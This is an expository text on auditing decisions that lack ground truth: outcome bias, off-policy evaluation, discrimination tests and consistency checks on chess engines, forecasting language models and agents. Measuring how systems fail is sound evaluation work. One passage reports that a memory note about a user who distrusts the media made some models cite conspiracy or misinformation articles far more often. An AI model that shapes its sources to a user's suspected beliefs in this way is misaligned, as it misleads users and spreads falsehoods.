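Baron and Hershey had the same students rate both versions, placed well apart in a list of 15 cases. Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. Afterwards, they asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, though they had shown the bias too.

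The outcome of the unchosen option also affected ratings. In a later experiment, a man chose $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his thinking at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, as a real reviewer would. A successful outcome raised ratings of the decision by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations. An auditor who wants an expert's opinion of the decision about S should therefore get it before the expert learns the outcome.

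Baron and Hershey do not conclude that outcomes are worthless as evidence. Their students had all the information the decision-maker had, but someone who has less can reasonably take a bad result as a sign that the decision-maker overlooked something. An auditor who has not read the 3,000 documents is in that position. But one result is weak evidence. Suppose a careful agent's decisions turn out well 80% of the time and a careless agent's 50% of the time, and the auditor initially thinks the two are equally likely. One good result raises the probability that the agent is careful from 50% to only 62%. Eight good results in ten similar, independent decisions raise it to 87%.

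Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that results measure decision quality directly only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Helzner studied language models that sorted insurance claims. Because experts are expensive and disagree, Helzner had no list of correct choices to compare the models' choices with, so he measured how consistent those choices were with one another.

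### Results that arrive late

The company won't know its purchasing cost for the year until the year ends. Until then, it can look at early signs such as late deliveries in the first three months. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses a statistical version of this idea, called a surrogate index, to evaluate language models. The auditor takes cases where both the signs and the result are available, learns to predict the result from the signs, and applies the prediction to new cases where only the signs are available.

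The prediction's errors must average zero under the new way of deciding, though individual predictions can be wrong. The auditor can check this with a small sample of true results from the new setting. If the replacement for S delivers on time for three months to secure the contract and then starts delivering late, a prediction based on long-standing suppliers will be too favourable. The auditor could detect this only after some replacements had served a full year.

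### Results that never arrive

If the company drops S, it will never see how S would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees the job performance of only the people it hires.

Off-policy evaluation uses records of similar decisions to estimate the missing results. It takes data collected under one policy, or rule for deciding, and estimates how well another policy would do. Suppose the company has records of 200 suppliers with quality problems and wants to know how many would have recovered if it had kept them all. Its buyers had an 80% chance of keeping a large supplier and a 20% chance of keeping a small one.

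| | Suppliers | Kept | Kept and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Small | 100 | 20 | 8 |

Of the 100 suppliers that the company kept, 68 recovered. But 68% is too high an estimate for all 200, because the buyers mostly kept large suppliers, which recover more often. Inverse propensity scoring corrects for this by dividing each observed result by the probability of the choice that produced it. Each large supplier then counts for 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 suppliers and each small one for 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5:

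(60 × 1.25 + 8 × 5) ÷ 200 = 57.5%

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, compare this with the direct method, in which a statistical model predicts each result, and then combine the two. Let *r* be the observed result (1 for recovery), *r̂* the model's prediction, *p* the estimated probability of keeping the supplier, and *I* a marker that is 1 if the company kept it and 0 if not. The doubly robust estimate is the average over all suppliers of

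*r̂* + *I* × (*r* − *r̂*) ÷ *p*

Suppose the model is crude and predicts a 70% chance of recovery for everyone, so the direct method gives 70%. The correction adds (60 − 56) ÷ 0.8 = 5 recoveries for the large suppliers and (8 − 14) ÷ 0.2 = −30 for the small ones. The net loss of 25 in 200 lowers the estimate to 57.5%.

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. If both are wrong, the bias is the average product of the two errors. For example, an error of 10 points in every prediction and of 10% in every probability gives a bias of one point. Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public datasets by hiding all but one randomly chosen outcome per case. Only the direct method was badly biased. Of the other two, the doubly robust method gave estimates that varied less.

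These methods need past examples of the choice in question. If the buyers had never kept a small supplier, no weighting could show how small suppliers perform when kept. If they had kept one in 100, that supplier's result would have to represent all 100. *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing* (2023) notes that pricing rules may contain so little randomness that these weights are unusable, even in doubly robust methods. An automated purchasing rule that always drops suppliers above a certain defect rate would likewise leave no examples of keeping them.

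The records must also contain everything that influenced both the choice and the result. The buyers may have kept those 20 small suppliers because they had visited the factories and liked what they saw. The other 80 would then have done worse than the 20 did, and the weighting would count each of the unrepresentative 20 five times. If the company assumes nothing about the 100 dropped suppliers, it knows only that between 34% and 84% of the 200 would have recovered, depending on whether none or all of the dropped suppliers would have.

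*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only partial answers when the decision-maker saw more than the records contain. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calculates worst-case bounds by assuming a limit on how strongly the unrecorded reasons affected the choices. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreement between decision-makers as another source of information. If cases reach buyers roughly at random, a lenient buyer's records show what happens to suppliers that a strict buyer would drop.

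A company can also create the missing data by keeping a random tenth of the suppliers that the agent recommends dropping. Each has a known one-in-ten chance of being kept, so each result counts for ten suppliers. For S alone, the company could continue to place a tenth of its usual orders. This would show whether quality recovered, but not how S would have handled the full volume.

Off-policy evaluation is much less useful for the individual steps of a run, for example when estimating from old transcripts how a new model would have done, because the weights of the steps multiply. If the old agent has a 90% chance at each step of doing what the new agent would do, the chance that it does so throughout is 0.5% over 50 steps and less than 1 in 10²²⁸ over 5,000. Gonuguntla (2026) adds in *The Replay Gap* that an agent's actions are free text, so the old model assigns almost no probability to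 the new model's exact words. Customers often cannot obtain these probabilities anyway, as *OTROPE* (2026) points out.

Gonuguntla also tested a simpler shortcut for predicting what would happen if a second model took over a programming task partway through. The shortcut uses the second model's own recorded run on that task. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the actual result was a success. The models were small and rarely solved anything, so this only hints at how the shortcut would do with stronger agents.

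For the purchasing agent, the company can avoid this problem by running the new version, at $50 a run, to see what it recommends. The company then has to estimate only the real-world effects of keeping or dropping S.

### Comparing success rates between groups

Lenders face the same gap in their data, because they see repayment only from applicants they approve. This complicates the outcome test, one of the most popular tests for discrimination. An older test, benchmarking, compares approval rates between groups, but a lower rate may only mean that a smaller share of that group's applicants can repay. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares repayment rates among approved applicants instead. If approved members of one group repay more often, the lender may be accepting only exceptionally good applicants from that group.

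Take an invented lender that approves everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' chances of repaying | half 95%, half 75% | half 75%, half 60% |
| Share approved | 100% | 50% |
| Repayment among approved applicants | 85% | 75% |

The lender applies the same threshold to everyone, and the weakest applicants it approves in both groups have a 75% chance of repaying. Yet the outcome test suggests that it discriminates against group A, whose borrowers repay more often, and the benchmark test suggests that it discriminates against group B, which gets fewer approvals. The repayment rates differ because half of group A is far above the threshold. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains this flaw in the outcome test, called infra-marginality because the average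 includes people well inside the margin.

The outcome test can also miss discrimination. Suppose half of group B has an 85% chance of repaying and half has a 75% chance, and the lender requires 80% from group B but still 70% from group A. Approved applicants in both groups repay at 85%, so the test finds no difference, even though the lender rejects members of group B who have a 75% chance of repaying and approves members of group A with the same chance.

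Search rates and success rates together do not always show which group is disadvantaged. In a hypothetical case from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures are consistent with officers searching red drivers when they estimate the chance of finding contraband to be above 30%, and blue drivers when they estimate it to be above 35%, which disadvantages the red group. They are equally consistent with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which disadvantages the blue group, provided that guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart.

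Their remedy is the threshold test, a statistical model that jointly estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk in each group. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and concluded that the outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. Because the rates alone can't determine the thresholds, they had to assume a particular shape for the spread of risk. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the results are sensitive to that choice.

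Gaebler and Goel propose reporting discrimination only when a group has a lower approval rate and a higher success rate. They prove that such a finding is correct if the ratio of the two groups' shares at each level of risk always rises or always falls as risk increases. In the lender's case, group A has the higher repayment rate but also the higher approval rate, so the combined test correctly finds no discrimination. It would also find none in the altered example, where the lender does discriminate, so the absence of a finding does not show that a lender is fair. If the ratio condition fails, as it does for the red and blue drivers with thresholds of 30% and 25%, the test can identify the wrong group as the one the police favour.

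They checked the condition on data about loans, law students, defendants and police stops, and found that it roughly held. These checks are approximate, partly because repayment data exist only for people who received loans. They applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found evidence of discrimination against Black and Hispanic people in searches.

Other researchers try to measure outcomes at the threshold itself. Gaebler and Goel describe work by Arnold and colleagues that does this when cases reach strict and lenient decision-makers almost at random. That approach doesn't suit a lender that uses one automated system for every application. All these tests also define discrimination as a difference in thresholds, so they can miss discrimination by a lender that ignores evidence of creditworthiness in one group but applies the same threshold to everyone.

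An auditor can test an automated lender more directly by submitting the same application twice and changing only the applicant's group. Researchers cannot do this with police stops, because they cannot change a driver's race and repeat the stop.

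## Shifting the inputs

The test with two copies of a loan application works even if nobody knows whether the applicant would repay. If the lender's two answers differ, at least one is wrong. The same reasoning applies to any decision that nobody can check directly, as long as someone can state a consistency rule for it.

### What a violation proves

This is metamorphic testing, the method that Chen and colleagues introduced. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied it to AI systems and gave the rule a general form. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be related inputs and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ the correct answers to them, which nobody needs to know. A consistency rule links a relation *P* between inputs to a relation *Q* between answers:

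if *P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) holds, then *Q*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) holds.

The auditor picks inputs that satisfy *P* and checks whether *Q* holds for the system's own answers, *f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ). If those answers were all correct, they would equal the *y*s and *Q* would hold. So if *Q* fails, at least one answer is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Papers on software testing, such as *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022), call the original input the source test case and each altered one a follow-up test case.

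*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. A forecaster puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and the chance that she wins by at least 5% at 50%. Anyone who wins by 5% has also won by 1%, so the forecasts cannot both be right. Setting both to 45% would make them consistent. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the forecast for the 1% margin was already right and the change makes it wrong.

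A violation sets a minimum size for the error. The two forecasts are out of order by 10 points, so their errors must add up to at least 10 points, and at least one forecast must be off by 5 points or more.

For an agent, whose decisions vary by chance, the rule applies to the share of runs that recommend "drop", not to single runs.

### Kinds of shift

Some changes to the inputs should not affect the result. Chen and colleagues' examples include a program that solves simultaneous equations by elimination. Reordering the equations does not change the solution, but it can change which equation the program starts from, so a program that handles this choice badly may give a different answer. Reordering an agent's documents likewise changes the steps it takes, but should not change its decision.

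Changing the units can expose a mistake that the auditor does not suspect. In the invented case, the agent mistook a rival's euro price for a dollar price. If the auditor had restated every price in dollars, the reported saving would have fallen from $400,000 to $100,000. The saving cannot depend on the currency of the price list, so the auditor would have known, before looking at any document, that one of the figures was wrong.

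For other changes, we know which way the decision should move, if it moves at all. If a rival raises its price and nothing else changes, the agent should not become more inclined to drop S. Fluri and colleagues applied this kind of rule to forecasts of sports records. The predicted record for the men's 100 metres in 2036 should not be slower than the one for 2032.

An auditor can also ask several questions whose answers constrain one another. An agent that puts S's chance of a late delivery next month at 30% should put the chance of no late delivery at 70%.

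Each kind of rule can break down, so the auditor should look for exceptions before running the test.

| Change in the invented case | What should happen | When the rule would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put the documents in another order | "Drop" equally often | An undated amendment replaces whichever contract comes before it |
| Give S an invented name | "Drop" equally often | S's public reputation is relevant evidence |
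| State lengths in inches instead of millimetres | "Drop" equally often | Rounding moves a part outside its tolerance |
| Raise the rival's price by 10% | "Drop" no more often | The higher price is a sign of better quality |
| Ask whether to keep S instead of whether to drop it | The same recommendation | Smaller orders from S are a third option |

### Choosing a shift that leaves the right answer intact

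If changing the input also changes the correct answer, the test will report a fault in a system that has none. For example, the rule that the shortest route is the same length in both directions fails in a town with one-way streets, where the drive home may be longer. Chen and colleagues offer another rule that works with or without one-way streets. If the shortest route from A to B passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the shortest distance from A to B.

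For a purchasing decision, the auditor can show a buyer the original and altered files before the runs and ask whether the right decision could differ between them. This check is quick when only the order or units have changed. Rewording is riskier because a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, so Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand.

Hand-checking becomes impractical when an AI system writes thousands of related questions. Yuan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the questions and used a language model to check whether each group had the intended relationship. The checking model rejected only 1 of 1,581 groups of opposites, but 35 of 404 sets of outcomes that were supposed to cover every possibility without overlapping. They then read 50 approved groups of each type and found no mistakes. As with clean runs, this result only sets an upper limit on the share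 of approved groups that are faulty, which is 5.82% for each type.

That limit is low enough if a system breaks the rule in half of the tests. If it breaks the rule in 3% of them, faulty questions could account for every violation. The auditor then has to read the violations, which is feasible because there are few.

### Reading order in the supplier case

Suppose the invented agent reads the 3,000 documents in date order, as the folder lists them. The auditor first confirms that every document carries its own date and that none depends on its place in the list. To test the claim that the order makes no difference, the auditor shuffles the folder differently for each test run. The auditor again plans 62 baseline runs and 62 test runs. The company already has 20 of the baseline runs, so it pays $5,200 for the other 104 runs.

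With the documents in their original order, 56 of 62 runs recommend dropping S (90%). With the documents shuffled, 44 of 62 do (71%). Taken together, 100 of the 124 runs say "drop", a share of 0.806, and the test statistic is

*z* = (56/62 − 44/62) ÷ √(0.806 × 0.194 × 2/62) ≈ 2.7

If order made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 6 to 33 points. The recommendation therefore depends on reading order, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

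The baseline reruns had already shown that the agent is sometimes wrong, unless dropping and keeping S are about equally good choices. The shuffled runs show that order, which has nothing to do with S, also affects the decision. They do not show that the original order is better, because shuffling raised the error rate from 10% to 29% if S should be dropped, but lowered it from 90% to 71% if S should be kept.

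The auditor can find out more by moving fewer documents. The harness may summarise older text when the agent's working memory fills up, leaving only a short note of whatever the agent read early. The auditor could keep the date order but move S's inspection reports to the end, then to the beginning, at $3,100 for each set of 62 runs. If the share of "drop" changes only when these reports move, the company knows which documents a buyer should read in full.

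### Exact rules in chess

Chess programs play far better than any person, so nobody can reliably grade their judgment of a single position. But the rules of the game supply consistency rules that a beginner can verify. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that scores each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They used four rules:

- Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling does not change the score.
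- Swapping the two sides' pieces, and whose turn it is, does not change the score.
- When a player has only one legal move, making it does not change the expected result.
- Making the move that Leela itself recommends should not change the expected result, apart from a small drift as the game gets closer to its end.

For the rotation rule they generated 200,000 positions at random. For each of the others they took 400,000 positions from master-level games.

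| Rule | Disagreement above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Small disagreements are common and large ones are rare, but Leela's score still moved by more than a quarter of its whole range in about 180 of 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

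More computation reduced disagreements, but less than proportionally. Leela examines possible continuations before it scores a position, and Fluri and colleagues raised the number from 400 to 3,200. On the recommended-move rule, this eightfold increase cut disagreements above 0.05 from 19.5% to 6.5%, a factor of 3, and larger ones by factors of up to 6.6.

The search method also affects how many failures an auditor finds. Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which started with 1,000 random positions and measured how much Leela's score changed when the board was turned by 180 degrees. It kept the positions with the largest changes, exchanged pieces between them, made small random alterations and repeated the process. Among 50,000 positions, it found disagreements above 0.75 in 0.09% of cases, against 0.01% for a random search of the same size. These are small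 counts, roughly 45 positions against 5. Two repeats gave 0.2% and 0.08%, so the advantage seems real, but its size is uncertain.

The directed search found fewer disagreements above 0.05 than the random search (8.9% against 15.0%), because it was designed to find the largest ones. An auditor looking for severe failures should therefore search for them deliberately, but not report the resulting rate as the failure rate in ordinary use.

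Skill did not determine consistency either. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of another program, Stockfish, adjusting the amount of search until each played about as well as Leela. On the recommended-move rule, the evaluations from the version with a neural network differed by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of positions, compared with 1.6% for the version with hand-written scoring.

### Forecasts that contradict one another

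An auditor can check whether forecasts follow the rules of probability without waiting for the events that would show whether they were accurate. Fluri and colleagues put 380 questions, in 1,220 variants, to two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They counted a violation of the rules as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
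| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rates for Bayes' rule look much worse than the others partly because Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the gap, so a gap of 4 points was enough to reach 0.2. The comparison between the two models is still fair, and GPT-4 improved much less on this rule than on the others. When Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions, they found that chance variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

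In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended this to ten rules and scored violations by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They counted a violation as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving two opposite outcomes a total probability of 110%. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models then available, failed the rule that opposite outcomes must total 100% in 58% of tests on questions from forecasting sites.

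Newer models still break such rules, though some do so far less than others. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, using a separate session for each question. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% for two neighbouring ranges and 81.67% for the two combined. A gambler who buys bets on the separate ranges and sells the same amount on the combined range profits whatever the return. On a total stake of $1, the profit is (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) ÷ 3, or about 1.1 cents.

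Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest consistent set. Since the true probabilities are consistent, the auditor can conclude, without waiting for any outcome, that at least one of the three forecasts must be off by 1.1 points or more.

The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant notes to the questions they asked GPT-OSS-120B. Notes saying that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or had a phone battery at 70%, significantly increased its inconsistency, and some notes increased it about tenfold. Little of this model's inconsistency is due to chance, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five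 repetitions.

Asking about all fourteen ranges in one question removed nearly all of the inconsistency. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two consistency measures that compare probabilities for outcomes of the same event. An agent that works for thousands of steps is more like the separate sessions, since it may estimate one figure at step 300 and a related one at step 4,000. An agent can also consist of several models. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), three models each gave a probability for a different one of three exclusive outcomes of the 2026 election for governor of New York, and their answers of 83%, 26% and 24% add up to 133%.

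A model can still give inconsistent probabilities when it has access to search. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool on 1,587 questions and found that its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%.

### Changing one fact about a person

Consistency rules can express fairness requirements for decisions about people. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether each of 1,560 suspects should get bail, based on their criminal records. They also made ten altered versions of each record, some better and some worse, by changing the number of earlier crimes or switching the current charge between a misdemeanour and a felony. For 78 suspects (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. An auditor can see that these pairs of decisions are indefensible without a legal expert deciding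 who deserved bail.

Researchers have long tested employers in a similar way. In a paired-application study, they send an employer two invented applications with equivalent qualifications that differ in one trait, such as the gender suggested by the applicant's name, and record which ones lead to an interview. A human employer would notice two identical CVs, so the researchers must also vary the layout and wording. An auditor can send exact copies to an AI screening system as often as they like, if the system starts each application in a new session.

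Pairing also makes small differences easier to detect. Take an invented screening agent that receives 500 applications, each under two names.

| Result for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Invites both | 180 |
| Invites only the man | 42 |
| Invites only the woman | 18 |
| Invites neither | 260 |

The invitation rates are 44.4% for men and 39.6% for women. An auditor who ignored the pairing would get *z* ≈ 1.5 and could attribute the gap to chance. But in 440 pairs the name made no difference, so the evidence is in the other 60. If the name had no effect, these should split about evenly. They split 42 to 18 in favor of men, which gives *z* = (42 − 18) ÷ √60 ≈ 3.1. The auditor should use many names, because a single name may also suggest an age, a region or a social class.

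In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) adapts such audits to agents. His software, TRACE, lets a researcher vary one part of an agent's set-up (the instructions, the tools, or the stored memory about its user) while everything else stays fixed. In his experiment, six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. The search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question, and the memory held either nothing or one of nine short notes about the user. Hagar ran each combination of model, question and memory ten times, for 3,000 runs. He shuffled the search results between repetitions but matched every run that had a memory with a run without one that used the same model, question and order of results.

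A note that the user liked a particular publisher raised the share of answers with that publisher among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user was a Republican shifted those citations to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. A note that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect, which chance could explain. Hagar's placebo, a note that the user kept a houseplant on their desk, had no detectable effect.

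Another note said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With this note, the models cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 6.3 more answers per hundred on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 went from citing such articles in 24% of answers to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited one. Because the note combined distrust with a theory, the experiment can't separate their effects.

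These results show what the choice of sources depends on, but only some of them show a mistake. A user who likes a publisher may want to see it first, so that change breaks no consistency rule. The houseplant clearly should not matter. Whether a user's party should matter is a policy question, which the auditor has to settle with the people responsible for the agent before calling the shift a failure. Hagar used very short memories and a simple open-source harness, so the effects in commercial products may be larger or smaller.

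For the purchasing agent, a similar test would add a note that the buyer who requested the review likes or dislikes S's sales manager. Changing stored results from S's past orders would be an assumption test instead, because those results are evidence about S.

### Consistent and wrong

A system can satisfy every consistency rule and still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their rules, including those on opposites and paraphrases.

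Consistency is still some evidence of quality. Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models and found that the more consistent ones also tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found that the strength of the link depends on which consistency rule is tested. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. On questions from news articles, forecasters that broke the rule about opposites less often were, if anything, slightly less accurate. Some of the overall link arises because more capable models tend to do better at both consistency and accuracy.

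This evidence becomes weaker once a developer trains or adjusts a system to pass. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the rule about opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues corrected a forecaster's answers with the same betting method they used to find violations. The answers became more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or reliably more accurate.

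Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts. Moving them to the nearest consistent set removed every violation and reduced the forecasting error by 2.8%. A language model without special training also produced fully consistent forecasts, but their error was 4% higher than that of the originals. A model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts reduced the error most, by 9.3%, but left some violations in place. Given the forecasts without the reasoning, it reduced the error by only 2.7%.

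In the invented case, an agent that recommended dropping every supplier would pass the tests of order, names and units, and the test with the rival's higher price. The company can detect such an agent by adding a shift that must change the decision, such as replacing S's records with those of a supplier that its buyers agree is excellent. If the agent still recommends dropping the supplier in most runs, its stable recommendation about S depended little on S's records.

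## Isolating assumptions one at a time

The recommendation to drop S may also depend on assumptions about things outside S's records, such as next year's tariff on imported parts or how soon a rival could start deliveries. The auditor can check each one with an assumption test, which changes that assumption and nothing else.

An auditor can run this test without knowing the right response in advance, which an input shift requires. If the rival needed 26 weeks instead of eight to start deliveries, competent buyers might disagree about whether to drop S. The test therefore rarely proves that the agent made a mistake, but it shows the company which facts to verify before acting on the recommendation.

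### The procedure

The auditor first lists the premises the decision could rest on. In the invented case, the brief says the tariff will stay at its current level, S's contract sets a fee for ending it early (the break fee), and the agent's own summary says the rival can start in eight weeks. The summary is the quickest place to look, but it may leave out a premise that mattered.

For each premise, the auditor picks an alternative that could plausibly be true, since a run in which the rival needs ten years would teach little. The auditor then has to change the premise everywhere it appears. If the tariff is in the brief, a spreadsheet and two emails, and the auditor edits only the brief, the test measures how the agent handles contradictions. Figures calculated from the tariff, such as the rival's delivered price, must change too. The demand forecast should stay the same, even though a real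 tariff rise might reduce demand, because the auditor is testing only one premise.

Suppose the auditor changes the rival's assumed start from eight weeks to 26. The agent then recommends dropping S in 31 of 62 runs (50%), compared with 56 of 62 baseline runs (90%), a fall of 40 percentage points (95% interval about 26 to 55). The recommendation depends heavily on the eight-week assumption, so a buyer should call the rival to check it.

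If the share had stayed at 90%, the auditor would need to check the transcripts for the new figure, because an agent that never opened the file with the start date would also show no effect. If the agent did read the file, the meaning of a lack of effect depends on the size of the change. A recommendation that stays the same under a somewhat higher break fee is robust, but one that stays the same under a break fee of $5 million suggests that the agent ignores break fees.

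### Premises missing from the list

The agent may have assumed that the rival can supply all 200,000 parts a year, though no document says so and the summary doesn't mention it. If nobody lists this assumption, it stays the same in every baseline and test run, so comparing the runs can't reveal it. The auditors would then correctly report that the recommendation survived every change they tested, even though they never tested this assumption.

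The auditor can add to the list by reading the six baseline runs that kept S and looking for anything the agent assumed differently in them. The auditor can also ask a buyer who disagrees with the recommendation what would have to be true for it to be right. Neither method guarantees a complete list.

Some assumptions are hard to list because they seem too obvious to state. For instance, an agent that keeps notes on suppliers relies on each rating being next to the right name. If the company merges two databases and the ratings shift down a row, every number is still in the file, but the rival now has S's rating.

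### Scores, names and positions

*REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) presents a test for this kind of premise in agents that store a history of actions and how well each one scored. The auditor changes one relationship in the history, then gives the agent the same new task and checks whether its choice changes.

The paper's example has four actions with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The first two, A and B, are enough to show how the test works. An agent that chooses A might be averaging the scores, picking whatever comes first in the history, or preferring the name "A". All three rules choose A on the original history, but they respond differently to the four changes.

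| History | Averages the scores | Picks the first record | Prefers the name "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: A 0.9, B 0.1 | A | A | A |
| Swap the scores: A 0.1, B 0.9 | B | A | A |
| Move whole records: B 0.1, A 0.9 | A | B | A |
| Rename in both history and menu: P 0.9, Q 0.1 | P (formerly A) | P (formerly A) | Unclear |
| Move only the names: B 0.9, A 0.1 | B | B | A |

The last change alters both the score attached to each name and the name's position, so it can't separate the two on its own.

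Hosted models vary between identical calls, so Xu and colleagues call the model twice in each condition. They measure how often a call in one condition disagrees with a call in the other, then subtract how often two calls in the same condition disagree:

corrected response = disagreement between conditions − average disagreement within conditions

If the change has no effect, the two terms are equal on average and the corrected response is about zero. When a decision has two options, the corrected response equals the square of the difference in rates. If a change cut the share of runs choosing "drop" from 90% to 70%, runs from different conditions would disagree 34% of the time, and runs from the same condition would disagree 30% of the time on average. The corrected response would be only 0.04. The 20-point fall is easier to interpret for the decision about S.

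In the main experiment, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, chose among four ways of selecting data to train a simple classifier. Xu and colleagues gave it 24 earlier records, constructed so that different rules would lead to different choices. Swapping the scores between actions gave a corrected response of 0.807. Because repeated calls agreed with one another, this means the swap changed about four choices in five. Moving whole records gave 0.000, as did renaming the actions in both the history and the menu. With and without the swap, the model always chose the action with the highest average past score.

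This is sensible behaviour, but it means a faulty record can mislead the model. In a longer task, the agent started with eight past trials, ran three new experiments and then submitted one of 96 possible set-ups. Its submissions scored 0.618 on average in a final test when the history was correct, and 0.359 when the scores in the history were swapped, even though the three experiments gave it chances to discover the error. With the same swapped history, a simple program that tried three set-ups at random and submitted the best one it had seen scored 0.443.

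Agents that fixed software faults recovered better. Swapping the scores of earlier repairs produced a response of 0.604 in the agents' first choices, but only 0.167 in their final choices. The average score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875.

A decision can change without getting worse. Xu and colleagues also tested a memory that holds 16 records and discards the oldest. Loading the same records in a different order changed which ones remained and often changed the decision (a response of 0.570), but the average result fell only from 0.673 to 0.668. An auditor who measures only results would barely notice this dependence on loading order.

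### Why identical test results are not enough

Xu and colleagues also built pairs of systems that could not be told apart by ordinary tests, because both systems made the same choices with their normal histories and with no history at all. They trained both to choose the action with the highest total score, after adjusting the scores so that low ones counted against an action. One system kept a running total for each action. The other was a small neural network that read the records in order and updated its memory after each one.

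Then Xu and colleagues moved whole records to new positions, which left the totals and the right choice unchanged. The systems with running totals never changed their choices, but the neural networks changed between 54% and 80% of theirs, depending on the pair. The networks' training histories had grouped each action's records together, and the training had not penalised them for relying on that arrangement.

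For any finite set of test cases, someone could build a lookup table that returns the same answers as the original system. The table ignores the history, so changing the history doesn't change its answers. Good results on past purchasing decisions therefore can't establish which facts the agent used to make those decisions.

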